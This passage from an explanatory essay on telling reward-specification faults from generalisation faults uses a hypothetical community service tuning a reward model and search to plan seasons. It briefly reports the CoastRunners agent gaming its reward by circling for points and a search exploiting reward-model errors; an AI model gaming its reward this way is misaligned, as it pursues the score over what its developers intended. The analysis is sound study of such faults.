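The best reason to keep the distinction is that different faults need different repairs. *Pop quiz* accepts this reason for one version of the distinction. If the feedback on actual training examples was bad, developers can improve the feedback. If the feedback was good but the system generalised badly, they can use more varied examples or change the training method. Some cases are also easy to classify. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, so its reward needed changing.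 The CoinRun agent needed training levels with the coin in other places.

In less clear cases, people can agree on what each part of the process is responsible for. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* recommends deciding in advance what the reward function should specify and what training should provide. The service could decide that its formula must include everything residents value, its survey must supply the weights and its software must find the best season. The missing practice sessions would then be a fault in the formula, even if a better survey might have revealed the omission.

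For a reward model, developers can run the tests one stage at a time. The service could first put the same questions to a representative sample of residents and train a new reward model on the answers. If the new model's rankings of complete seasons match those of an independent panel, the problem was limited data. If it still gives no weight to the dance classes because no question mentions them, the service needs different questions. If the model's rankings match the panel's but the resulting seasons are poor, the service should have the panel judge those seasons too. When the panel dislikes a season that has a high reward, the search has found an error in the reward model. If the season's reward is low, the search has failed to find the seasons the model rates highly.

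The order of repairs also matters. If the service improves its search first, the true value drops by 3.27 until someone corrects the objective. If it corrects the objective first, the season stays the same, and a better search then lowers the true value by only 0.32. Correcting the survey as well removes that loss.
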